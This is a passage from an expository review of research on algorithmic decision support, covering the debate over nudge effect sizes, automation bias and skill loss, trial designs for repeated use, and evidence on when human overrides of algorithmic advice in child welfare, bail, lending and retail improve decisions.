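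Under the formula, a recommendation with 50% confidence moves her half as far as a certain one, even though it is no better than a coin toss. The same advice moves her further when the values of the facts are high. Both effects are odd and unlikely to be literally true of people, though a model can predict decisions well without describing thought accurately.

For delayed advice, the person answers first and then sees the recommendation, without the confidence figure. The model shifts her score by one amount if the machine agrees with her and by another if it disagrees. Li and colleagues don't know anyone's exact weights, so they average over a range of plausible ones. After her first answer, they drop any weights that would have produced the opposite answer. In the example, she first said "no", so she will change her mind only if the disagreement moves her score by more than 0.3.

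In the explanation-only version, the machine highlights the facts that most influenced its prediction but does not show the prediction. The model scores the highlighted facts and the other facts separately, turns each score into a probability of "yes", and averages the two, weighted by how much attention the person pays to the highlights. In the example, the fact in favour of "yes" gives a probability of 62% and the fact against gives 31%. If the machine highlights the fact in favour and she gives it 70% of her attention, the average is 53% and she says "yes". If she splits her attention equally, the average is 47% and she says "no", so highlighting can change her decision even without a recommendation.

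### The diabetes experiment

To test the model, Li and colleagues asked online workers in the United States to judge whether patients had diabetes. Each worker saw six facts about a patient, including age, body mass index and blood glucose. They did five practice cases and learned the right answers, then judged 30 more patients either alone or with one of the three kinds of help. The machine was right 87% of the time, and its explanations highlighted two of the six facts. After removing inattentive workers, the researchers had data from 202 people.

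They estimated a typical set of weights from the 53 people who worked alone, which predicted unaided decisions correctly 67.3% of the time. For each of the other participants, they used half of the person's decisions to estimate how far the advice shifted these weights, then predicted the other half. The model predicted 80.0% of decisions correctly for immediate advice, compared with 76.8% for the best standard machine-learning method. For delayed advice, the figures were 82.5% and 81.2%. For explanations alone, the model did slightly worse than the best alternative, at 71.5% against 72.8%.

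The model's main practical advantage is that it needs little data about each person. It starts from how people generally behave and only has to learn how advice affects each user, whereas a standard method starts from nothing each time. When Li and colleagues trained both on fewer decisions, the standard method's predictions got much worse, while the model's barely changed. This would matter for software that advises a doctor in her first week.

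The workers also took a three-question test with tempting wrong answers, which measures whether people tend to think before answering. Immediate advice had more influence on reflective people, who got every question right, than on intuitive people, who got every question wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the reflective people noticed how good the machine was. This is possible, but nobody told the workers whether the machine's advice was correct, so they could only have judged it by how sensible it looked.

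When advice came after people had given their own answer, reflective people again responded more than the others, but only if the advice matched their answer. In the model, matching advice makes a trusting person more certain of her answer without changing her decision. When the advice differed from their answer, the groups' responses did not differ significantly. Asking people to answer first may therefore give them a good deal of reassurance, in addition to any rethinking it prompts. Li and colleagues note that in earlier experiments delayed advice could reduce over-reliance, but possibly increased under-reliance.

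Explanations had more influence on intuitive people than on moderately reflective ones. The paper's introduction also contrasts intuitive people with reflective ones, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The workers were laypeople judging patients from six facts, whereas doctors have far more information and practice. The published results also measure how well the model predicted people's decisions, not whether advice made those decisions more accurate.

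### The dispute over average effects

Decision-support designers borrow many of their nudges from behavioural science, where researchers have argued for several years about whether nudges work at all. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, where 0 means the nudge made no difference and 1 means it moved the average person by as much as people typically differ from each other. They also found what they called moderate publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

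Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, replied that the bias was severe and that Mertens and colleagues had mostly ignored it. Their correction combines two sets of models. One estimates how likely journals are to publish different kinds of results, and the other checks whether small, imprecise studies report larger effects than big ones, as they would if small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The method gives more weight to the models that fit the data best.

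The table shows the average effects before and after the correction. Because some studies reported several results, Maier and colleagues ran the correction once on all the results and once on only the most precise result from each study.

| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, most precise results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information (what people are told) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
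| Structure (how options are arranged, including defaults) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance (help with following through) | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The letter's main analysis leaves open whether nudges have an effect on average, though the letter's title is easy to misread as a finding that they do nothing. The data fitted a zero average and a nonzero average about equally well. When the researchers used only the most precise results, the data favoured a nonzero average by about three to one, which is weak evidence that nudging works. The evidence against informational nudges is much stronger, with the main analysis favouring a zero average by 34 to 1. For a clinic's software, this suggests that pre-ticking an order is more likely to change behaviour than rewording a message, although the estimate for structural nudges such as pre-ticking is very uncertain.

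Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied within every category except finance, so some nudges may work well even where the average is zero. The Replication Index blog post *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) focuses on this variation in a reanalysis of the same data. It criticises both Maier and colleagues and a second team, whose correction put the average at about −0.01. Both corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve's centre is near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire, yet 91% of the published effects are positive. To account for the gap, the models assume that researchers left many negative results unpublished.

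According to Replication Index, the published data fit another explanation just as well, that most nudges have tiny positive effects and a few have large ones. In that case, few negative results are missing. The near-zero average therefore depends on assuming that effects follow a bell curve.

This is a good criticism of the corrected averages, but the post's replacement is less convincing. It takes the part of each fitted curve above zero and reports the average of that part, which is 0.26 for Maier and colleagues' method and 0.44 for the other team's. That average is always positive, even if the nudges have no effect overall, and a designer can't ensure that a new nudge will fall in that part of the curve. The post also applies a method that uses only the positive results and doesn't assume a bell curve. This method predicts that about 72% of the statistically significant positive results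 would be significant again in an exact repeat. That is decent evidence that many published successes are real, but it doesn't show whether a new nudge will work.

Some effect sizes in the collection, including the largest, mean little. In the study with the largest effect, researchers served bigger portions in a cafeteria on some days, and customers ate more. The recorded effect was 3.08 standard deviations, but many customers finished their main course and so had identical scores. This made the standard deviation unusually small, which inflated the effect. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80 standard deviations. According to Replication Index, it is also doubtful whether serving more food counts as a nudge.

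In *Meaningless Means #2*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) object altogether to averaging effects across nudge studies, because doing so mixes invalid tests with valid ones and combines results that can't sensibly be compared. An average across cafeteria portions, pension defaults and reminder letters doesn't describe the effect of any of them.

### Nudges outside academic journals

One way to avoid publication bias is to study a full set of trials, published or not. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, did this with 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people. The trials came from two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that design and test nudges for governments. On average, a nudge increased the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, an 8.0% increase over the comparison group. In a sample of trials from academic journals, the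 average increase was 8.7 percentage points, or 33.4%.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by academic trials that were too small, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* explains that DellaVigna and Linos assumed the nudge units had not reported selectively because the two had access to the comprehensive record of trials. If they are right, an effect of one or two percentage points is realistic for a typical government nudge. An effect that small can still be worthwhile, since a letter that costs almost nothing can reach millions of people.

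Larger reviews have not settled the matter. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and boosts, covering 6,327 randomised trials. The average effect was 0.173 before they corrected for publication bias and 0.063 afterwards. The corrected effect is small, but their analysis strongly favours an effect above zero. Because the figure includes incentives, it isn't an estimate for nudges alone. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) corrected for the same bias and found no evidence that behavioural interventions without incentives effectively mitigate climate change.

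*Emotion Beyond Bias* describes another review of reviews, limited to nudges, which covers 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect size was 0.27, and one method of correcting for publication bias left it almost unchanged at 0.29. A different correction, for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, reduced it to 0.004. The reviewers warned that such corrections can go too far. Because two reasonable methods gave such different answers from the same studies, more studies of the same quality are unlikely to help much in determining the size of the effect.

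*Emotion Beyond Bias* also reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depended on whether they already wanted the option it favoured, but not on whether they were deciding automatically or deliberately, or on whether someone told them about the nudge. If this holds for decision support, hospitals could be open about their nudges without making them much weaker. The findings also cast doubt on definitions that limit nudging to people's biases and habits, and perhaps on Ganapini and colleagues' plan to choose nudges according to whether they encourage fast or slow thinking.

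How long a nudge's effect lasts depends on the behaviour. A default pension plan has to work only once, whereas a nudge to take medicine has to work every day. The effects of regular home energy reports fade by 10–20% a year after the reports stop, so some of the habit remains. Most decisions in a clinic are repeated. A doctor sees a new patient every few minutes, and software that nudges her each time risks annoying her.

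### Nudges to clinicians

The kidney alert raised the share of recommended orders by 15 percentage points, about ten times the average effect in the nudge units. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the alert also supplied medical information. But it suggests that nudging a professional at the moment of decision can work better than sending a letter to the public.

*Enhancing goals of care discussions* reviews nudges that encourage clinicians to talk to seriously ill patients about what they want from treatment. Clinicians tend to put off these conversations, so a prompt might help even if it contains no new information. The review found 51 studies, of which 37 reported enough data to combine. On average, the nudges multiplied the odds of a conversation by 4.17. If 10% of patients would otherwise have had one, this would raise the share to about 32%.

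The effect varied widely around this average. The review's prediction interval, the range where the effect of a similar nudge in a new setting would probably fall, ran from 0.37 to 46.74. With the same starting point of 10%, a hospital that introduced such a nudge could end up with anywhere from 4% to 84% of patients having the conversation. Leaving out the two most influential studies lowered the average to 3.30 and narrowed the interval to between 0.55 and 19.60, so a nudge could still reduce the share of patients having the conversation.

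The studies were also weak. None of the 16 randomised trials had a low risk of bias, and six had a high risk. Nearly all of the other studies had serious or critical problems, because a hospital that introduces a nudge may be making other changes at the same time. The outcome is also fairly easy to change, because a clinician can hold and record a conversation that doesn't help the patient much. There is reasonable evidence that nudges can increase these conversations, but it gives a hospital little idea of what would happen on its own wards.

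### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Nudge trials usually count how many people do what the nudge encourages. Trials of algorithmic advice need a stricter test, because the advice is sometimes wrong and people should then ignore it. The aim is complementarity, in which the person and the machine together decide better than either alone. Improving on the person alone is much easier. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who always saw the risk score predicted better than people who never did, but not as well as the algorithm alone.

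This gap is a common concern in research on human-AI teams. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations among the research on how people and algorithms can combine badly. In this research, some people over-rely on an algorithm out of automation bias or because its answer becomes an anchor for their own. Others ignore good advice because they distrust algorithms or have seen too many pointless alerts.

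Wang and Baiocchi cite Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), who found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Both findings can be true, even of the same person, if people start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust when they see it fail. Other studies have found that early mistakes in particular make users sceptical later. A user's trust in an algorithm may therefore depend partly on luck, because one of two equally accurate systems may happen to make its errors earlier.

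Wang and Baiocchi's mathematical model of growing automation bias shows why average accuracy is a poor guide to over-reliance. In the model, a person becomes more likely to agree with the machine each time she uses it, whether or not its advice is right. Suppose the machine is right 80% of the time and her own unaided answers would match its answers 60% of the time, which makes her right 56% of the time. If the first piece of advice raises her agreement to 70% and long use eventually raises it to 90%, her accuracy rises to 62% and then to 74%, even though she also accepts more of the machine's wrong advice.

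By this measure, automation bias has helped her a lot. But she used to disagree with the machine 40% of the time when it was wrong, and now she does so only 10% of the time. If her job is to catch the machine's errors, she has become much worse at it. By contrast, if an expert who is right 90% of the time on her own came to agree with this machine in every case, her accuracy would fall to 80%.

Overall accuracy alone would not show the change in error detection, so researchers should also report how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, to the extent that they can tell which advice was right.

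### Skill loss

A person who relies on a machine may also get worse at working without it. Unlike over-reliance, this problem becomes visible only when the machine is unavailable. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied it among doctors who perform colonoscopies, after several centres had begun using AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) reported that AI assistance makes people less persistent and worse at working independently.

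Wang and Baiocchi cite both studies but call the evidence for skill loss "nascent" and say that how to measure it is an open question. The colonoscopy study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so a change in their results could reflect a change in patients, workload or staff as well as a loss of skill. Someone who gives up sooner may still know how to solve the problem, so reduced persistence is not quite the same as lost skill. A hospital would want to know which problem it had, because more practice might restore a lost skill, while a tired or unmotivated doctor needs something else.

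Using a machine can also improve people's skills, as it did in Bastani and colleagues' kitchen game and perhaps at Penda. Their skills presumably improve or decline depending on whether they try to understand the advice or just accept it.

### Why repeated use complicates experiments

The simplest way to test a decision-support system is to switch it on for a random half of the patients. Hospitals like this method because it is easy to run. For instance, software can show the advice only for patients with even record numbers. But each doctor then sees some patients with advice and some without, and the advice she saw in the morning may affect how she treats a patient without it in the afternoon.

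Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects that such a trial mixes together. Each compares the outcomes of a doctor's decisions at a given point in time under two different histories:

- The global effect compares having advice on every decision so far with never having had it.
- The immediate effect compares having advice for the first time now with never having had it.
- The habituation effect compares having advice on every decision so far with having it for the first time now.
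- The skilling effect compares having had advice until now, and then losing it, with never having had it.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. In the example of growing automation bias, the immediate effect on accuracy is 6 percentage points and habituation eventually adds 12, so the global effect is 18. Suppose a hospital randomises by patient. Each doctor gets advice for only half of her patients, so she never becomes as used to it as she would if the hospital switched it on for everyone. Her agreement with the machine on advised cases settles at 80% instead of 90%, and a long trial would show a benefit of 12 points, one-third less than the global effect.

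The error can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi model alert fatigue by assuming that doctors trust the system a little less each time they see it make a mistake. In a trial where they see only half of its mistakes, they trust it more than they would in normal use, so the trial overestimates the system's benefit. This version assumes that doctors quickly learn when the advice was wrong, which often isn't the case. In a third version, doctors gradually learn when to trust the system and when to overrule it. Randomising by patient then underestimates the benefit, because doctors get less practice.

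Researchers can avoid the problem by randomising doctors instead of patients, as Agweyu and colleagues did in Kenya. This gives a fair estimate of the global effect as long as the doctors don't influence each other, but it can't show how much of the effect was there from the start and how much developed with use. If advice harms decisions at first but helps later, the hospital should let doctors practise before they use it on real patients. If it helps at first and the benefit fades, the hospital might offer refresher training or show the advice only where it is most likely to help. Even then, researchers can't tell from the numbers whether the benefit faded because doctors stopped thinking or because they stopped reading the alerts, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing them.

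The proposed solution is a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some doctors always have the advice and some never do. Others start without it and get it at different, randomly chosen times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. Comparing doctors who have just received the advice with those who have never had it gives the immediate effect. Comparing those who have always had it with those who have just received it gives the habituation effect. Comparing those who have just lost it with those who have never had it gives the skilling effect.

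Penda's data lack the last comparison. If Penda switched AI Consult off for a random group of clinicians and they still made better decisions than clinicians who had never used it, that would be much stronger evidence that they had learned from it. The same design could test for skill loss in endoscopists, which would show up as a negative skilling effect.

The design's main drawback is that it needs many people, because it splits them into many small groups. In simulations of growing automation bias, Wang and Baiocchi compared how close each design's estimate came to the true global effect, counting both bias and random error. When past use strongly influenced doctors, the new design was more accurate than randomising by patient once the trial had about 175 doctors. It needed about 833 when the influence was half as strong, and about 3,678 when it was a quarter as strong. For alert fatigue,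 it needed about 5,827 even when the influence was strong. Few hospitals could run a trial of that size. In a smaller trial, it may be better to accept some bias, or to randomise doctors and not try to separate the effects.

Doctors also talk to each other, and one doctor's complaints about an alert can turn a colleague against it before she sees it. They compete for the same beds and tests too, so advice that sends one doctor's patient to intensive care may leave no room for another's. Where doctors are likely to affect each other in these ways, Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole clinics, which requires even more participants.

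Most researchers have not accounted for repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 took account of how users' behaviour changes. Their method assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. When developers update a system using its users' responses, the users and the software change together, and Wang and Baiocchi leave measuring this joint change to future work.

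## When human overrides improve decisions and when they do not

Updating a system from its users' overrides makes sense only if the overrides are better than the advice they replace. A person can improve on the advice if she knows something the system doesn't, or if she judges the same facts better. Many overrides meet neither condition, and the ones that do are hard to identify because people usually see only the outcome of the option they chose.

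### The override rule

Suppose a shop's algorithm predicts that it will sell 100 umbrellas next week. The manager knows about a festival nearby, which isn't in the algorithm's data, and correctly expects it to add 20 sales. The best forecast is then 120. In general,

best estimate = algorithm's estimate + effect of private information

Private information here means anything relevant that the person knows and the algorithm doesn't use. It can include a known flaw in the algorithm, such as a tendency to underestimate sales during school holidays. If the manager has no private information, she should leave the forecast alone.

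*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) reports that people tend instead to average their own estimate with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know anything the algorithm doesn't. The paper calls this naive advice-weighting. Suppose the manager gives both estimates equal weight, and her own reading of the sales data is always 10 too high. The table shows what she would predict in a week with a festival and in an ordinary week.

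| Method | Festival week (right answer 120) | Ordinary week (right answer 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own estimate | 130 | 110 |
| Average of the two | 115 | 105 |
| Algorithm plus private information | 120 | 100 |

Averaging makes her follow the algorithm too closely in the festival week, when she knows something useful, and not closely enough in the ordinary week, when she doesn't. No fixed weight corrects both errors, because to get the right answer she would need to give her own estimate two-thirds of the weight in the festival week and none in the ordinary week.

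Averaging the two forecasts can still work well. If half of all weeks have a festival, the average squared error is 25 for averaging, 100 for the manager alone and 200 for the algorithm alone. But if only one week in twenty has a festival, the algorithm's average squared error falls to 20, and the shop would do better to ignore the manager's forecasts. Whether overrides help on average depends heavily on how often people know something the algorithm doesn't.

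Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment where participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants did tend to average, which increased their error by 20–61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which facts the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it used them. This makes sense because the manager can't tell whether the festival is private information unless she knows what data the algorithm uses. If the algorithm already accounts for the festival, adding 20 counts it twice. In a third experiment, encouraging participants to depart from the algorithm only because of private information reduced the error by 34%.

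Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse a similar kind of double counting, which they call correlation neglect. If a loan officer and an algorithm both mark down an applicant because of the same missed payment, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. An officer who treats the algorithm's view as independent of her own will become too confident.

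Another remedy, proposed in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, is to ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking for their own forecast. The manager would then enter "+20" instead of 130. This helps because people read the same data inconsistently. If she reads the sales data 10 too high one week and 5 too low the next, a designer can't correct her forecasts by subtracting a fixed amount, but asking only for the adjustment avoids the error. If she were always 10 too high, the designer could subtract 10, and both questions would work equally well. The advantage shrinks if she is also inconsistent about the private information, putting the festival's effect at 5 one day and 40 the next. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

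Professionals also find it difficult to combine their knowledge with a machine's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists could evidently use the extra information but had trouble using the predictions.

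Overconfidence may be one reason human overrides fail to improve decisions. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people who checked facts with an AI's help responded too little to its confident predictions, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information and less because they distrusted the AI. The best arrangement in the study let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases.

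Feedback can reduce overconfidence. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, describes a hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues. When managers learned how well they had done at choosing workers, the share who delegated to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50%.

### Overrides that caught the machine's mistakes

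A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether professionals notice wrong advice. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. The score combined predictions of whether each child would be removed from home and whether the hotline would receive another call about the child. If the removal score reached 18, the screen displayed a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

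The fault made some database queries return zeros, so the software calculated some families' scores without parts of their history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared the corrected ones with those the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls, excluding those that the law required workers to investigate.

The workers used the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after they had it, but among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They did not always follow the label, though. They investigated only 66% of the calls that carried it, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

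Workers did best when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because the county then accepted more than half of the families whose scores were too low for services, but only 15% of the other families in the same range.

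Workers were less likely to notice scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, so they corrected the tool mostly in the direction of caution. By contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland in which judges tended to go along with recommended sentences for violent crimes when human error had made them too lenient, but tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh. The mistakes people catch may therefore depend on which kind they worry about, as well as on what they know.

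De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they had heard the calls and could still open the original records. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether people who started later would do as well. The tool showed scores without explanations. Listing its inputs might have revealed the missing history, or might have discouraged workers from checking the records themselves.

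The study doesn't show that the workers could beat a working tool. They often recovered information that the tool should have had, and the researchers judged them mainly against the corrected score, which is only a prediction. Among calls that deserved the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score the screen displayed. De-Arteaga and colleagues interpret this as successful correction, but the same pattern would appear if workers largely ignored the score in serious cases. The increase in investigations after the tool was introduced suggests that they didn't ignore it completely.

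In a field experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), loan officers also caught an algorithm's mistakes. The experiment varied whether officers had limited or rich information about each applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. In all four combinations, officers and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. Studies of human-AI teams often fail to find this complementarity.

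Lu told ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from correcting it in fairly few cases. Officers were most useful when they noticed that the algorithm seemed to contradict itself. For example, it might recommend rejecting an applicant while listing factors mostly in the applicant's favour. Officers who saw such contradictions were more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and their disagreement was more likely to improve the decision. Their corrections saved good applicants from rejection without significantly increasing risky approvals.

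Loan officers did not make better decisions simply by disagreeing with recommendations more often, and too much disagreement made their decisions worse. Showing them the rationale for a recommendation barely changed how often they disagreed, but it helped them disagree in the right cases. The article's introduction misleadingly says that officers did better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" recommendations, but the experiment varied what they could see. If a bank only tells its staff to be sceptical, they might override more often without getting better at choosing which recommendations to override.

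Further evidence for human review in lending comes from LendingClub, an online lender that used an algorithm to set interest rates and randomly selected some borrowers for human review. *Second Opinions* compares borrowers with identical credit profiles and finds that reviewers raised the rates considerably. Their changes helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's own prediction, so the reviewers seem to have noticed risks that the algorithm missed.

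### Overrides that made decisions worse

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in which judges in a US city saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

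A judge sees things that are missing from an algorithm's data, such as how a defendant behaves in court. But this information improves a prediction only if it is related to the outcome, and a vivid impression may not be. The hotline workers could check the records for a family's history, whereas a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will return to court. Still, a court that banned all overrides to prevent the bad ones would also lose the good ones made by its most skilled judges.

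Public pressure does not seem to make judges better at choosing when to override. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they soon returned to their usual behavior afterwards. The rate of pretrial misconduct, which the algorithm was supposed to reduce, barely changed.

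The most direct test of overrides took place at a retailer of replacement car parts. The company used an algorithm to identify poorly selling parts so that shops could free the shelf space, but its buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) compared shops that followed the buyers' overrides with randomly chosen shops that ignored them. The experiment lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

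Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, but they increased it by more than 23% for parts that were new to the market. The overall result was negative because most parts were mature or in decline, and the algorithm did better on those.

The likely reason is that a new part has no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, whereas buyers can ask around. While a car is under warranty, its dealer handles repairs and orders parts directly from the manufacturer, so manufacturers learn early which parts are wearing out. In interviews, the buyers said they often heard such news from suppliers. For an old part, the sales history already contains most of what a supplier could tell them. The overrides helped where buyers had plenty of private information and hurt elsewhere, which is close to what the override rule would predict.

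*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes an experiment at a car-parts chain in which merchants could adjust the sales forecasts that an inventory algorithm used, while the algorithm still worked out what to stock. This increased profits by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. The gains were largest for parts with high margins, little sales history and large suppliers.

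Having people correct forecasts and leave final decisions to machines fits the override rule well, because merchants can contribute a fact without working out its consequences for thousands of shelves. But the two experiments tested different decisions, so the change from a loss to a gain may have causes other than this division of work. Kesavan and colleagues also found that better forecasts did not necessarily bring better profits. A small error on an expensive part can cost more than a large error on a cheap one, so judging overrides by forecast accuracy alone may reward some that don't raise profits.

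### The outcome that nobody sees

Shops can test whether overrides improve decisions by ignoring some of them at random, but a hospital could hardly do that when a doctor decides to withhold a drug. Without such an experiment, researchers see only what happened after the override and have to estimate what would have happened if the person had followed the advice.

Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 100 defendants, and a judge overrides it by releasing 20 of them, four of whom then miss court. Whether she chose well depends on how many of the 100 would have missed court if released, which is unknown because the other 80 were detained. If 40 would have missed court, a random selection of 20 would have included about eight of them, so the judge chose well. If 20 would have, a random selection would also have included about four, so she did no better than chance.

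The opposite override is even harder to evaluate. If the algorithm recommends release and the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. Similarly, a lender can see which approved borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. Overly cautious judges and lenders therefore leave very little evidence of their mistakes.

Researchers can partly make up for the missing outcomes if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges then release some defendants whom stricter judges would have detained, and the behavior of those defendants is evidence of what detained people would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical tools for measuring the accuracy of overrides when researchers see only some outcomes. These methods require assumptions about defendants whom almost no judge releases,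 so they are less direct than the car-parts experiment.

When an outcome can't be observed, researchers sometimes construct it. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. Officers added more to profits when they collected and used more "soft" information, which is hard to record in a database. They added less when they were tired, averse to algorithms or had interests that conflicted with the company's.

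These findings are plausible, but they depend on an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the AI. In slides titled *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a discussant points out that the estimate assumes a borrower would be equally likely to default under the AI's terms and the officer's. This is doubtful because the size, length and interest rate of a loan can all affect whether a business repays it. If an officer halves the loan and the business repays, the calculation would count the same kind of success whether she judged the borrower correctly or made the loan easier to repay.

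Reviewers at LendingClub raised interest rates for some borrowers who later defaulted, but higher rates also make default more likely. *Second Opinions* argues that the reviewers had mostly recognised borrowers who were already risky. If that is wrong, the overrides partly caused the defaults that seemed to justify them.

In the county's hotline data, De-Arteaga and colleagues could see whether services were provided only for families that a worker had decided to investigate. A social worker's decision to open a case is also a human judgement rather than ground truth. The fault was useful to researchers because it altered the scores by accident, whereas deliberately displaying false scores for real children would have been unethical. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a field experiment in this setting.

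In a few settings, researchers can compare the results of human decisions with what full automation would have produced. The special issue's introduction describes a study by Bianchi and Brière of investors who received automated suggestions for rebalancing their portfolios and could ignore them. Leaving the final decision to investors cost very little compared with what full automation would have earned.

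In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Suhr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) asked 1,408 participants to choose items to pack into a bag, maximising their total value without exceeding a weight limit. The puzzle had a known best answer, and participants received suggestions from models of varying quality. They improved on the suggestions of many models, but would have improved more by using the suggestions rationally. Paying them for better answers had no detectable benefit, which suggests that poor overrides aren't always due to a lack of effort. The study can't test the value of private information, because everyone saw the same items.

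### Control and willingness to use an algorithm

Letting people override a system can be worthwhile even if their overrides are bad, because some people won't use a system they can't change. This reluctance is a form of algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that people were more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts if they could modify them, even slightly. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* lists this kind of control as a known remedy, along with better interfaces and well-timed explanations.

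Letting people change an algorithm's forecasts can reduce overall error even if their changes make those forecasts less accurate on average, because more people may then use the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm's forecasts are off by 10 points on average and people's own forecasts are off by 16. If people can't change the algorithm's forecasts, 40% of them use it, and the average error across everyone is 13.6. If they can change them, 75% use it. Their changes raise the algorithm's average error to 11, but the average error across everyone falls to 12.25.

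This argument holds only if people can ignore the algorithm. If a company requires its staff to use the forecasts, letting them adjust the forecasts this way only raises the error from 10 to 11. The company would then need another reason to allow changes, such as evidence that its staff have private information. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people knowingly gave up some accuracy for control, so users' satisfaction with an adjustable system is weak evidence that it helps them decide better.

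In a field experiment by Yang and colleagues, summarised in the special issue's introduction, customers were more willing to take AI-based financial advice when a human adviser was involved, particularly for riskier investments. The adviser did not change the quality of the advice, but customers benefited because they acted on good advice they would otherwise have ignored. If the advice had been bad, the adviser's involvement would presumably have harmed customers by making them more willing to follow it.

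Algorithm aversion is also not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, describe earlier experiments in which people agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system" than from a person. The preference persisted after they saw the system make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task matters. Most studies of aversion involve predicting the future, where even the best algorithm will often be wrong, while most studies of automation bias involve diagnosing something that people could in principle check.

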